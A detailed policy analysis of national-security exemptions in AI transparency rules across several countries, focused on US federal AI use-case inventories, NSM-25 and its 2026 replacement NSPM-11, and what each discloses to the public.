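Korea's Act has no general public inventory of government AI, so the exclusion removes little from public reporting. It mainly removes duties such as telling people they are dealing with AI, managing the risks of "high-impact" uses and, for developers of the largest models, reporting safety measures to the science ministry. CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), a translation of the Act, shows that the high-impact category includes student assessment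 and some public services, which have little to do with intelligence work.

The United Kingdom's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is a government policy with no statutory basis. Central departments, and many other public bodies that deal directly with the public, must publish a record of each algorithmic tool that significantly influences decisions about people or interacts with them. They can withhold information on grounds modelled on the Freedom of Information Act, which include national security and defence.

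This exemption covers disclosure, and officials apply it according to the damage publication would do, not simply the tool's purpose or the department using it. For example, a department could publish a record of a border screening tool but leave out the indicators that would help someone evade it. Readers would still learn that the tool exists, whereas if officials withhold the entire record, nothing appears on the government's website. Someone who suspects that information is missing can make a freedom of information request and challenge a refusal before the Information Commissioner, but the Freedom of Information Act does not cover MI5, MI6 or GCHQ.

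Canada's 2019 Directive on Automated Decision-Making, issued by the Treasury Board, requires federal departments to assess the impact of software that makes or supports administrative decisions about people, and to publish the results before using it. As issued, the directive did not apply to "national security systems". The exclusion depends on the type of system, so in practice the department responsible for a system has to judge whether it qualifies. If a system is excluded, the public has no assessment to read.

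Under the directive, departments should also release government-owned source code for the systems it covers, unless the code processes secret data. The national security exclusion probably hides less than its wording suggests, because much intelligence work, such as Canada's equivalent of the intercept summaries, involves no administrative decision and would be outside the directive anyway. The exclusion matters more for systems that help officials decide on security clearances or screen travellers.

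**Italy.** Law 132 of 2025, which supplements the EU Act, took effect in October 2025. Article 6 excludes work from the law only if both its purpose and the institution doing it qualify. The exclusion covers national security work by the intelligence services, defence work by the armed forces, and certain national security work by the police and the national cybersecurity agency.

Like the Council of Europe treaty, the Italian law requires excluded activities to respect fundamental rights. It also provides for a regulation on how the article's principles apply to intelligence work. The government can adopt that regulation under a 2007 intelligence law that lets each such decree set its own publication rules, so the regulation may go unpublished.

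### Comparing the tests

| Instrument | Form of exemption | Test | Who decides | Public trace of the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe treaty, national security | Scope exclusion, optional for each party | Purpose | Each government | None required |
| Council of Europe treaty, defence | Scope exclusion | Subject matter | Each government, in practice | None required |
| South Korea | Scope exclusion | Purpose | The government, by decree | The decree, but no list of systems |
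| United Kingdom | Disclosure exemption | Harm from publication | The department | A redacted record, or none if officials withhold all of it |
| Canada | Scope exclusion, with a disclosure exemption for source code | System | The department, in practice | None for an excluded system |
| Italy | Scope exclusion, with a possible unpublished rule | Purpose and institution | The body concerned, within a list set by law | The list of bodies, but not their uses |

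The British design removes the least from public view. The department still has to account for the tool, and it needs a reason to withhold each piece of information. This advantage disappears if officials routinely withhold whole records. The standard is also only a policy, so its effect depends largely on how willingly departments comply.

Among the scope exclusions, a strict purpose test such as Korea's should remove the least, because an agency's recruitment, purchasing and office work stay covered. But outsiders will find it hard to check, since often only the agency knows what it uses a system for. An institution test removes more, but anyone can see which bodies are excluded and ask their ministers or overseers about them. Italy's combination has some of both advantages. A system test is the hardest for outsiders to monitor, because they would need to know which systems exist and what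 else runs on them.

A government could reduce the difference between these designs by publishing a yearly total of the uses each agency has excluded, which none of the four scope exclusions requires. A total for a whole agency would rarely help an adversary, and it would let a parliament notice if the number doubled.

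## National security systems and the US inventory of government AI

The Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies are entirely exempt from the US inventory of government AI. Every other agency may leave out AI that is part of a "national security system", and many civilian departments have such systems. The White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024) listed the officials with duties over AI in these systems, including the Secretary of Defense and the heads of Justice, Homeland Security, Energy, State, the Treasury and Commerce.

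### The statutory definition

Congress defined "national security system" in a 2002 law on federal information security. The definition, now at 44 U.S.C. 3552(b)(6), covers any information system that an agency or its contractor uses or operates and that meets at least one of six criteria. Congress also told NIST to help agencies apply the criteria. *Guideline for Identifying an Information System as a National Security System* (Barker, 2003) turns each criterion into a yes-or-no question.

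| Criterion in the statute | How Barker's guideline applies it |
|---|---|
| Involves intelligence activities | Anything the intelligence agencies may do under Executive Order 12333, plus some domestic counter-drug and counterterrorism intelligence |
| Involves cryptologic activities related to national security | Signals intelligence, and products that secure national security communications |
| Involves command and control of military forces | A commander's planning and direction of assigned forces |
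| Involves equipment that is an integral part of a weapon or weapons system | Only weapons of the US armed forces, and weapons of mass destruction |
| Is critical to the direct fulfilment of military or intelligence missions | The mission's manager judges what is critical; routine administration, such as payroll, does not count |
| Is protected at all times by procedures for classified information | Any system that stores, processes or communicates classified information |

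The criteria depend on what a system does or holds, not on which agency owns it. For example, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a civilian body that licenses power plants, starts its *Authorizing Official Program Guidance Documents* with the same checklist. An army recruiting website is probably not a national security system.

The definition is broad in two ways. The first four criteria require only that a system "involves" the listed activity, however slightly, and the exception for routine administration applies only to the fifth. Payroll software doesn't qualify just because an army needs it to pay soldiers, but it does qualify if it runs on a network that is always protected as classified. An AI tool for drafting job advertisements could therefore be exempt, even in a civilian department, if it runs on such a network. Barker's last question is slightly broader than the statute because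 it omits the words "at all times".

### Who makes the designation

The head of each agency appoints an information security official, who determines which of the agency's systems qualify as national security systems. The official may use a different checklist, provided the decision is based only on the statutory definition, but should record an answer to each of the six questions. If a military or intelligence mission depends on another agency's system, the mission's manager must notify that agency. The designation ends when the manager reports that the system is no longer critical.

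The guideline provides for disputes only within the government. An agency that disagrees with a mission manager can take the matter to OMB and to the Committee on National Security Systems, which sets security standards for these systems. Disputes over classification go first to an internal challenge programme, then to the Information Security Oversight Office, and finally to the National Security Council. People outside government could request the completed checklist under FOIA, but that law covers only access to records, so they could not use it to challenge the official's answers.

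In 2023, OMB consulted the public on its first full set of rules for agencies' use of AI. OMB's *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024) reports that commenters feared agencies could exempt systems with only a trivial national security purpose, which would shield AI used in policing and immigration. OMB replied that agencies do not designate national security systems lightly, because the law limits the grounds for doing so and the designation brings strict cybersecurity controls.

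Those controls deter an agency that would have to secure a new system from scratch. They deter an agency that already runs a classified network much less, since adding another AI tool to it may cost little. OMB's summary gives no example of an agency misusing the designation, but misuse would be hard to detect because agencies don't have to publish how many AI uses they exclude this way.

### From M-24-10 to the 2025 reporting guidance

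The consultation led to M-24-10, which OMB issued in March 2024 under the title *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*. It did not apply to AI "when it is being used as a component of" a national security system. The word "when" means that the same model remains covered in an agency's ordinary systems. Commenters had also asked about systems that serve both national security and other purposes, and systems that civilian and intelligence agencies share. OMB declined to change the exemptions and did not explain in its reply how to treat a shared system.

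OMB cited the Advancing American AI Act, the 2022 statute that required the inventories, as its reason for exempting the intelligence agencies and the Department of Defense. It exempted national security systems in other agencies on the basis of President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which reserved them for a separate memorandum, later issued as NSM-25. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so that basis no longer applied.

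M-25-21, which replaced M-24-10 in April 2025, kept the exclusion for national security systems. The Executive Office of the President explained that other policy governs these systems and gave three examples: the Defense Department's responsible AI strategy, its directive on autonomous weapons, and the ethics principles of the Director of National Intelligence. All three come from defence or intelligence bodies, so they are an odd choice of guidance for a national security system at a civilian department such as the Treasury. The examples did not include NSM-25, which was still in force and covered civilian departments.

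OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) requires agencies to report every AI use except AI that is a component of a national security system, AI used within the intelligence community, and most basic and applied research. Agencies that are unsure whether to include a use should include it. OMB had put earlier guidance online, but FedScoop, which obtained a copy of the 2025 version, reported in *The US government's annual tally of AI uses is on its way* that OMB circulated it only within government.

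An agency can also withhold a use from the public version if the law allows, for instance under a FOIA exemption. It still reports the use to OMB, and if only some details are sensitive, it must publish the rest. Under the guidance, an agency can't withhold a use to avoid embarrassment or to conceal inefficiency or violations of law. None of these limits apply to an excluded use, because the agency doesn't have to report it to OMB.

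OMB's *Guidance for 2024 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting per EO 14110* (2024) required agencies to submit metrics on AI uses they did not have to list individually, including the Defense Department's. The 2025 guidance dropped this requirement. The metrics would not have covered national security systems, which were outside M-24-10 altogether, but they could have given some idea of the scale of other unlisted uses. OMB still requires published totals in one narrow case. An agency that waives a safeguard for a use it withholds from the public must include that use in a published count.

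### What the Department of Defense must report

Congress exempted the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration also calls the Department of War, from the inventory requirement. The department does not have to send OMB a list of its AI uses, publish one, or certify that its staff use common commercial AI. Unlike other large departments, it can also leave its most important AI uses out of its public AI strategy.

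Despite the exemption, the department must still follow the rest of M-25-21. For AI outside national security systems and outside its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, it has the same risk management duties as a civilian department. It must stop any high-impact use that doesn't comply. If it waives a safeguard, it must inform OMB within 30 days and publish a summary that gives the reason. It must also publish a compliance plan every two years until 2036.

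Suppose a military hospital uses AI to help diagnose patients. The use is probably high-impact, so the hospital needs an impact assessment, but it doesn't appear in any public inventory. Under M-25-21, the public would normally learn of the use only if the department waived a safeguard or decided that the use was not high-impact, despite being on OMB's list of purposes presumed to be high-impact.

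At the end of 2024, when similar rules applied under M-24-10, the Department of Defense's *Statement on DoD's Compliance with M-24-10 and Transparency of AI Use* (2024) reported no waivers and no plans to issue any. The public therefore learns very little about individual uses even when the department complies well. The department also said it was building an internal inventory that follows the requirements for other agencies, so it should be able to count its uses, although the inventory rules don't require it to release the total.

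### What the inventory contains

OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* (2024) listed 1,757 uses from 37 agencies on 17 December 2024, one day after the deadline. Later submissions raised the final total to 2,133 uses from 41 agencies. The inventory grew by 69% from that total in 2025.

AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, which rebuilds the 2025 list from OMB's consolidated file, confirms the total of 3,611 entries and counts 445 as high-impact. Five agencies account for just over half of the total.

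| Agency | Entries for 2025 | High-impact |
|---|---|---|
| Health and Human Services | 447 | 2 |
| NASA | 425 | 1 |
| Veterans Affairs | 367 | 215 |
| Energy | 340 | 29 |
| Justice | 314 | 114 |
| Homeland Security | 238 | 55 |
| All agencies | 3,611 | 445 |

Agencies marked only 1,040 of the uses in the inventory as deployed. Another 1,479 were in development or acquisition, 440 were pilots and 314 had been retired.

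High-impact uses made up 12.3% of the 2025 inventory. In 2024, 16.5% of entries were in the Biden administration's equivalent category of uses that affect rights or safety. The earlier definition covered AI that "significantly" influenced an outcome, while the current one requires the AI's output to be a principal basis for a decision. Agencies decided that another 110 uses, which OMB presumes to be high-impact, were not. Including those would raise the 2025 share to 15.4%, so the narrower definition may explain much of the fall. In FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings called the new definition "extremely narrow". Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, said it could confuse some officials and give others a loophole.

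### Entries that name a frontier model

The inventory has no field for the underlying model, so any count of uses by model depends on vendor and product names. GovExec found 102 uses of Microsoft's Copilot, an assistant built largely on OpenAI's models, and 25 of Anthropic's Claude. If these don't overlap, they make up 3.5% of the 2025 entries. Some of the Claude entries may be out of date, because the Trump administration later ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's software.

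*Cursory analysis of LLMs in the US Gov* (2025) used a quick semantic search of the 2024 inventory and found about 115 entries, or 5%, that involved large language models, the type of AI behind chatbots. Only 44 matched the term "gpt". GAO counted 282 generative AI uses for 2024 at 11 agencies alone, a quarter of their entries, so the search probably missed many. But generative AI also includes image tools and smaller models, and many entries don't name a product.

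By a rough estimate, 150 to 300 entries in the 2025 inventory, or 4% to 8%, name a frontier model or a product built on one. Such entries are rare among the 445 "high-impact" uses, those with the most serious consequences. AI Analytics' *The vendor field, exactly as agencies reported it* found a vendor entry for only 115 of them. Seven of those 115 name Microsoft or OpenAI, and none name Anthropic or Google. One of the seven is a Drug Enforcement Administration pilot of a chatbot that answers employees' questions about internal policy.

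These figures greatly understate how much civilian agencies use frontier models. Unless a use is high-impact, OMB lets agencies collectively report 20 common types of commercial AI use, including drafting documents, summarising reports and writing code. For each type, *Consolidated AI Use Cases* (2025) from OSHRC, a small commission that hears workplace safety disputes, gives only a yes or no, a product name and a range for the number of licences, such as 1 to 100.

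A large department can fill in much the same form for a chatbot that its whole staff uses. FedScoop quoted Eric Ueland, OMB's deputy director for management, as saying that more than three quarters of the large agencies had given at least one major chatbot to 10,000 or more employees in 2025. The public therefore sees only an outline of most civilian use of frontier models, because of administrative convenience rather than national security.

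### The FBI, Homeland Security and Energy

Some agencies do both intelligence and ordinary government work. By law, only the intelligence elements of the FBI, the Department of Energy and the Department of Homeland Security belong to the intelligence community. The rest of each agency must report its AI, except for AI that is in a national security system or otherwise excluded. The inventory could therefore include a tool that FBI agents use in fraud investigations but omit the use of the same tool by the bureau's intelligence analysts.

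The FBI listed Amazon Rekognition, a commercial image-analysis service, in its 2023 inventory. According to FedScoop's *Trump White House issues internal federal guidance on AI reporting*, the entry did not appear in the Justice Department's 2024 inventory, even though that inventory had grown from about 15 entries to 241. The omission may have an ordinary explanation. According to the notes in the Department of Justice's *AI Inventory*, the department merged entries where several offices used the same commercial tool for the same purpose, and it withheld some information as sensitive to law enforcement.

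The FBI may also have stopped using Rekognition, or moved it to a national security system or to its intelligence staff. The national security exemption would explain the disappearance only if the FBI had made one of those moves. Withholding or relabelling seems more likely, because four of the FBI's high-impact entries for the following year, 2025, give the vendor only as "AI Service Provider". One of them covers object detection, translation and text recognition, so it could conceivably include Rekognition, but the published file doesn't give enough detail to tell.

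Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), part of Homeland Security, lists a high-impact use called "Facial Recognition for National Security Investigations". The vendor field contains only "Law Enforcement Sensitive". A purpose test like the EU's might well have excluded this use, but the US test requires more than a national security purpose, and ICE presumably runs the tool outside any national security system. The US exclusion can therefore be narrower for civilian agencies than its name suggests.

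Reporting can also be inconsistent within one department. Brookings found that ICE marked uses as not high-impact when the AI's output was not the principal basis for a decision. Customs and Border Protection, in the same department, marked such uses as high-impact. The Justice Department downgraded nine law enforcement uses between 2024 and 2025. Downgraded uses across government included a system that sorts threats reported to FBI field offices. The downgraded uses stayed in the inventory, but agencies don't have to answer the questions about testing and appeals for uses that lack the high-impact label.

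The Department of Energy's case depends on how M-25-21 defines "agency". The term excludes government-owned facilities that contractors operate, such as laboratories that do national defence research. Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, which design nuclear weapons, are two such laboratories. OpenAI has supplied models to Los Alamos and Anthropic to Livermore, according to *Cursory analysis of LLMs in the US Gov*. AI uses at these laboratories could be left out of the inventory, even when they involve open science on an unclassified computer, unless they count as use on the department's behalf.

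The Department of Energy reports at least some AI at contractor-run laboratories. Nine of its high-impact entries have the vendor field filled in, and all nine come from Idaho, Oak Ridge and Savannah River. They include three custom generative AI tools for designing nuclear reactors and an Oak Ridge project whose entry names OpenAI.

### Gaps with other causes

Many of the inventory's gaps would remain even if Congress and OMB abolished every national security exemption. The research exclusion probably has the largest effect on the count. A NASA spokeswoman told FedScoop that the sudden jump in the agency's total came from changes in reporting, including the addition of research uses, and not from any major change in actual use. The Department of Energy's total has also risen and fallen, and in 2023 the department attributed an increase to clearer instructions on what counted as research.

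The inventory also has many blank fields. According to AI Analytics, about 71% of the 445 high-impact entries have no information on pre-deployment testing, and a similar share have none on impact assessments, independent review or appeals. Only 16 entries list an established appeal process. These figures slightly overstate noncompliance, because agencies have to complete the fields only for fully deployed uses. But Brookings looked only at deployed high-impact uses and found that more than 85% lacked at least some of the required information.

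National security can't explain much of this, because nearly half of the high-impact entries come from the Department of Veterans Affairs, which mainly provides healthcare and benefits. Friedler told FedScoop that the department had described its safeguards in more detail in 2024. She accepted that it might still be taking the same care but publishing less about it.

Some information was published late. The administration moved the publication deadline from 2 December 2025 to 28 January 2026 after a 43-day government shutdown. EPA first posted its inventory on 10 February and posted revised files in April and May. Other uses may never have entered the inventory process. Brookings notes that the inventories do not account for AI deployed through the Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting body that President Trump set up in 2025.

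Deliberate withholding from the public file is harder to measure. AI Analytics counts 24 entries that agencies declined to describe, 15 of them from NASA and none from Justice, Homeland Security or Energy. That is a minimum, because OMB also lets agencies remove a use from their public inventories entirely. OMB would know how many uses agencies had removed, since its form includes a question about this for each use, but it does not collect equivalent figures for national security systems.

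## The separate US rules for national security AI, 2024 and 2026

AI in US national security systems is exempt from the public inventory, but since October 2024 it has had its own rules. President Biden set them in a memorandum, NSM-25, and a companion framework. On 5 June 2026 President Trump rescinded both and signed NSPM-11, a much shorter memorandum that leaves most of the detail to documents officials had not yet written. Both presidents kept nearly all reporting inside government. The biggest change for the public is that the 2024 framework's successor may stay secret, while anyone could read the original.

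### The 2024 memorandum and framework

The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) covered the government's own use of AI and much else, including visas for foreign engineers, chip supply and the testing of commercial models. For government use, it ordered a framework as the national security "counterpart" to M-24-10, OMB's rules for ordinary agencies. The White House published the framework the same day, and a committee of senior officials could revise it without a new presidential memorandum.

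Every use of AI by a federal agency was supposed to come under one of the two sets of rules, but there were exceptions. A footnote in the White House's original framework excluded most basic and applied research, as well as any evaluation of a product solely to decide whether to buy it. (The plain-text copy in AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024), part of a database of AI policies, omits the footnote.) An intelligence agency could therefore evaluate a new frontier model for purchase without following the framework, as long as it didn't yet use the model in its operations. A separate Defense Department policy, Directive 3000.09, covered AI in autonomous weapons.

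### Prohibited and high-impact uses

The framework prohibited nine uses of AI. For example, agencies could not remove human control from actions critical to a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. They also could not let AI make the final decision on someone's asylum claim, or circulate an intelligence report based solely on AI output without a clear warning to readers.

Other prohibitions were weaker than they looked. The bans on suppressing free speech and on disadvantaging people for characteristics such as race or religion applied only to unlawful conduct, which agencies had to avoid anyway. The military could use AI to estimate casualties, which FedScoop listed as a prohibited use, if it tested the system rigorously and trained staff oversaw the results. The framework also banned targeting people based "solely" on their exercise of constitutional rights, as Faiza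 Patel of the Brennan Center for Justice noted in the online journal Just Security, but an agency can usually point to some additional reason.

Most of the safeguards applied to "high-impact" uses, where the AI's output was a principal basis for a decision or action that could create or worsen significant risks to national security, human rights, privacy or safety. The framework presumed that certain activities were high-impact, including identifying people in real time from biometrics alone for military or police action, classifying someone as a suspected terrorist, and running malicious software that rewrites itself without human oversight. A separate category with extra safeguards covered AI that influenced the hiring, promotion or medical diagnosis of government staff.

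Much everyday use of frontier models would have fallen below this threshold. The intelligence agency in the earlier example uses a model to summarise intercepts and draft job advertisements. Summarising intercepts would have counted as high-impact if officers relied mainly on the summaries to label someone a terrorist suspect, or if the AI alone produced the finished intelligence report. Otherwise the agency would not have had to assess either use, or even list it in an internal inventory.

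### Safeguards and waivers

From 22 April 2025, agencies had to follow minimum practices before any high-impact use. They had to write a risk and impact assessment, test the system in a realistic setting, check it for unlawful discrimination, train its operators and keep monitoring it. If the benefits did not meaningfully outweigh the remaining risks, the agency was not supposed to use the system.

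Agencies often have no access to a commercial model's training data. In such cases, the agency had to obtain a sufficient description of the data from the supplier. This would have given officials some information that frontier developers rarely publish, but the agency did not have to publish it either.

The framework also called for an independent evaluation of each high-impact system "to the extent practicable". As under OMB's rules for civilian agencies, the evaluator could work for the agency that wanted to use the system, as long as they were not directly involved in developing it.

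An agency's Chief AI Officer could waive any of these practices for a particular application, for up to a year at a time. The officer had to find in writing that the practice would increase risks to privacy, civil liberties or safety, unacceptably impede critical operations, or cause exceptionally grave damage to national security. The officer could not delegate this decision and had to review every waiver each year.

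### Who received the reports

NSM-25 and the framework created many reporting duties, but only a few of them led to publication.

| Document | Recipient within government | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly inventory of high-impact uses | Agency head and the President's national security adviser | Not required |
| Notice of each waiver | Agency leaders at once; department head and national security adviser within three days | Not required |
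| Yearly total of waivers, and how many were active | None specified | Required, in unclassified form |
| Yearly report by privacy or other oversight officials | Agency head, at a minimum | As far as secrecy rules and other law allowed |
| Each department's guidance on AI | National security adviser, before issue | Where feasible, with a possible classified annex |
| Prohibited or high-impact categories that a department added | National security adviser | Required, with a possible classified annex |
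| Yearly summary of frontier model tests by NIST's AI Safety Institute | The President and, as appropriate, other agencies | Not required |
| Yearly progress reports from departments | The President | Not required |

The documents on this list that had to be public would have shown the rules and the number of waivers, but might not have revealed a single use of AI. The waiver totals would also have been hard to interpret. If a department reported 12 waivers, readers would have needed to know whether it had 15 high-impact uses or 1,500, and only officials had the inventory of those uses.

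NSM-25 also had a classified annex. The memorandum disclosed that one of the annex's subjects was countering adversaries' use of AI. Departments had to report progress on their tasks under the annex, so it evidently gave orders as well as background information. Nobody without a clearance could check whether those orders changed how the published rules worked.

### Objections to the 2024 rules

The main objection at the time was that nobody outside the executive branch would check how agencies applied the rules. In Just Security, Ashley Deeks, a law professor and former National Security Council lawyer, called national security AI a "double black box" because agencies use opaque algorithms inside secret operations. Deeks argued that agencies working in secret should have to justify their decisions to people at some distance from the work. NSM-25 required several reports to the President and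 the national security adviser but none to Congress.

The framework did require privacy officers to include every waiver in their reports under Section 803 of a 2007 counterterrorism law, and those reports go to Congress as well as to agency heads. But it gave Congress no right to see the inventory or the risk assessments, so Deeks's point is still largely correct.

Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official, objected that intelligence agencies would be "grading" their own "homework" on waivers, and noted that the framework did not require an external oversight board. The framework's assignment of roles supports her objection. The Chief AI Officer decided on waivers, could also serve as the independent evaluator, and was responsible for promoting AI and removing barriers to its use. Even a conscientious official in that position would have reasons to approve a system that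 colleagues want.

Patel doubted that privacy and civil liberties officers would make up for this. Their earlier reports often lacked detail, and similar offices at Homeland Security had repeatedly failed to stop abuses such as religious profiling. Patel also pointed out that the public would not know which programmes came under the national security framework and which under OMB's rules, so it is hard even to tell what safeguards an agency should have followed.

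Other assessments were more favourable. Breaking Defense described the aim as regulating sensitive uses without slowing the US in its technology race with China. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist and former White House official, found the protections stronger than required, though with many exceptions. He also liked that officials could update the framework more easily than the memorandum. That flexibility did not help the framework survive a change of president, as Patel had warned.

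### What took effect before the rescission

The framework and the classified annex existed from the day Biden signed NSM-25. How much agencies did after that is less clear.

Trump took office 88 days later, so the outgoing administration was responsible only for the earliest deadlines. Agencies that lacked a Chief AI Officer or an AI governance board had 60 days to create them. Their chief AI officers had 45 days to form a coordination group. The minimum safeguards and the departments' guidance were due in April 2025, and the first progress reports to the President in July. By then Trump had revoked the executive order that called for NSM-25.

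The new administration nevertheless left NSM-25 formally in force for more than 16 months. It seems to have given the memorandum little weight, since M-25-21 did not list NSM-25 among its examples of policies for national security systems. The safeguards formally applied for a little over 13 months, long enough for one round of progress reports and at least one public total of waivers.

It is unclear whether departments wrote those reports, published the totals or completed the risk assessments. This is partly because, under the rules, the inventory and the notices of waivers, which would be the best evidence of compliance, went to the national security adviser.

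### What NSPM-11 orders

In NSPM-11, the White House says it wants agencies to make the most advanced frontier models broadly available to national security staff "without delay". The memorandum also requires rigorous testing and makes commanders and agency heads responsible for protecting civil liberties. It forbids national security agencies to use AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or conduct unauthorised or unlawful surveillance. However, it does not define a category of high-impact uses or list safeguards that an agency must put in place before using a system.

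NSPM-11 rescinds NSM-25 and "associated guidance", a term it does not define. The term must cover the 2024 framework, which existed only to implement NSM-25. It probably also covers the guidance that departments wrote under the framework, but another clause requires agencies to update their policies after the new guidance comes out, which suggests that some older policies were to remain until then.

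The rescission took effect immediately, but the replacement policy was not due until 3 September 2026. Unless officials finished early, agencies had about three months with no government-wide policy specifically governing AI in national security systems. They still had to follow the general bans in NSPM-11, existing law and any department policies still in force.

NSPM-11 requires the Committee on National Security Systems and the director of OMB to write a new governance policy for AI in national security systems, "including implementation and reporting requirements". It does not specify what agencies must report or who should receive the reports. The policy should be as consistent as possible with M-25-21, "to the extent appropriate".

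NSM-25 had a similar qualification, calling for the framework to match OMB's rules as closely as possible where this was feasible, appropriate and lawful. The more important change is that NSPM-11 does not call for the new policy to be public, as the same sentence of NSM-25 did for the framework.

The new policy could require more internal reporting than the old framework. The inventory OMB requires under M-25-21 covers ordinary uses as well as high-impact ones, so a policy that followed it closely would require an agency to record its use of AI both to summarize intercepts and to draft job advertisements. But the drafters could decide such an inventory is inappropriate for secret work. If they did require one, they would almost certainly keep it inside government.

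**The classified annex.** NSPM-11 orders an annex by the same date to deal with "sensitive national security issues". It doesn't indicate what subjects the annex will cover or name an official who must write it. NSM-25 gave more information about its own annex.

**Security practices and test methods.** NSPM-11 allows for some publication. It required defence and intelligence officials to submit baseline AI security practices to the White House and OMB by 3 October 2026 "for review prior to publication". They also had to submit standard methods for testing national security AI, at appropriate classification levels, with publication only "where appropriate".

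Publishing the methods would help outsiders judge whether agencies test AI sensibly, but it would not reveal which models an agency had tested or how they performed. NSPM-11 has no separate requirement to publish results, and NSM-25 had none either. The methods are separate from the classified benchmark under Executive Order 14409.

### The updated directive on autonomous weapons

NSPM-11 also requires the Department of Defense to update Directive 3000.09 by 3 September and to review it every year. The directive sets out how senior officials oversee the development, testing and use of autonomous weapons. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the original in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the last revision was in 2023.

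Public debate has focused on what the update should change. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues for a limited revision of the definitions because people cannot agree on what counts as an autonomous weapon. The definitions matter for oversight because they help determine which weapons need senior review.

A new public version of the directive would still leave much unknown. The department has disclosed little about how it applies the directive or which weapons have gone through the review, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). Outsiders can read the directive but have little evidence about whether the review ever stops or changes a weapon.

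It is unclear whether the administration has issued the updated directive, the governance policy or the classified annex, although all three deadlines passed in September. NSPM-11 does not require officials to publish any of the three or to announce that they have finished them. The public may learn only that the annex exists. The governance policy is a greater concern, because it could contain the basic rules for AI across the intelligence agencies and much of the military, and the 2024 version was public.

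### The two memoranda compared

| | NSM-25 and its framework | NSPM-11 |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Yearly list of high-impact uses for the national security adviser | None in the memorandum; the new policy could add one |
| Risk assessment | Required before any high-impact use, unless waived | General duty to test systems, but no specific assessment; the new policy could add one |
| Waivers | From safeguards, for up to a year and renewable; yearly totals public | Only from the duty to end certain suppliers' contracts, for up to a year; no public total |
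| Reports to Congress | No new report, but privacy officers had to add waivers to existing reports | None |
| Publication | Framework public; departments' guidance and oversight reports public where possible | No duty to publish the new policy; annex classified; test methods public "where appropriate" |
| Outside testing | NIST to lead voluntary, unclassified tests of frontier models, but not tests for national security use | No role for NIST; agencies may run joint exercises with willing companies |

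The row on waivers covers two different kinds of waiver. Under the 2024 framework, a waiver let an agency skip a safeguard on a particular AI system. Under NSPM-11, it lets an agency keep working with a supplier whose contract it would otherwise have to terminate. An increase in waivers would therefore have been a warning sign about safeguards only under the 2024 framework.

The testing rules also changed less than it may seem. NSM-25 made NIST's AI Safety Institute the main contact for developers who volunteered their models for testing. If companies cooperated, the institute was supposed to test at least two unreleased frontier models within 180 days for dangerous capabilities, such as helping to build biological weapons. Agencies that ran or funded their own safety tests had to share the results with the institute within 30 days, subject to secrecy rules.

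This gave a civilian body a broad view of model testing, but NSM-25 explicitly left the evaluation of AI for national security use to the agencies that wanted to use it. The institute could find that a model was dangerous in general, but it was not responsible for checking whether an intelligence agency's own system worked properly. NSPM-11 omits NIST and the duty to share results with it, so it reduces outside review of the models more than outside review of how agencies use them.

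The rescission removed few facts about individual uses from the public record, because the 2024 rules required agencies to publish almost none. It did remove the published rules, the yearly waiver totals and the duty to make guidance and oversight reports public where possible. These would have let outsiders know what agencies were supposed to do and ask why they had made exceptions. The new policy could restore the inventory and the risk assessments, but the public documents would return only if officials chose to publish more than NSPM-11 requires.

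### Did the old rules slow adoption?

The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, a fact sheet published with NSPM-11, defends the change by saying that NSM-25 burdened AI adoption with "ideological mandates" and made the military dangerously dependent on single vendors. Some burden is plausible, since impact assessments and realistic tests take time. "Ideological mandates" may refer to the framework's checks for bias, or to its instruction that Chief AI Officers promote "equity and inclusion" in AI governance.

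However, neither the fact sheet nor NSPM-11 gives an example of a system that the old rules delayed. The fact sheet also cites agreements in May 2026 with eight leading AI companies to put their technology on the military's classified networks. NSM-25 was still in force then, which weakens the claim that it slowed adoption. The administration may have already stopped applying NSM-25, but rules that weren't being applied could hardly have been slowing adoption in 2026.

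The complaint about single vendors is even harder to connect to the text of NSM-25, which directed officials to simplify purchasing so that less experienced companies could compete, and to give the government access to a wide range of AI systems. Agencies may still have become too dependent on one supplier despite these instructions.

The change also had supporters outside the administration. Writing for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, Rocco welcomed the plans to update military AI policies and recruit technical staff in *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*. Small Wars Journal (2026) described a shift from putting governance first to putting speed first, which seems accurate for the priorities, though not for every provision.

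### Safeguards removed or postponed

The strongest criticism came from the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group. Its *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) objects that NSPM-11 mentions constitutional rights but gives agencies little guidance on protecting them, whereas the old framework prohibited certain uses and set concrete safeguards for others. This is right about the memorandum, though the governance policy could still include similar safeguards. But the White House chose to remove the old ones before the new policy was ready, and if it keeps that policy secret, the public won't be able to tell whether the safeguards have returned.

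EPIC also criticised NSPM-11 for referring to the privacy and civil liberties of "American citizens", since constitutional and privacy protections also cover many noncitizens. The memorandum cannot remove those protections, and it requires agencies to follow applicable law. But the wording could still affect how carefully an agency examines a system that mainly affects immigrants. The 2024 framework dealt with this more directly by treating AI that significantly influences immigration decisions as high-impact.

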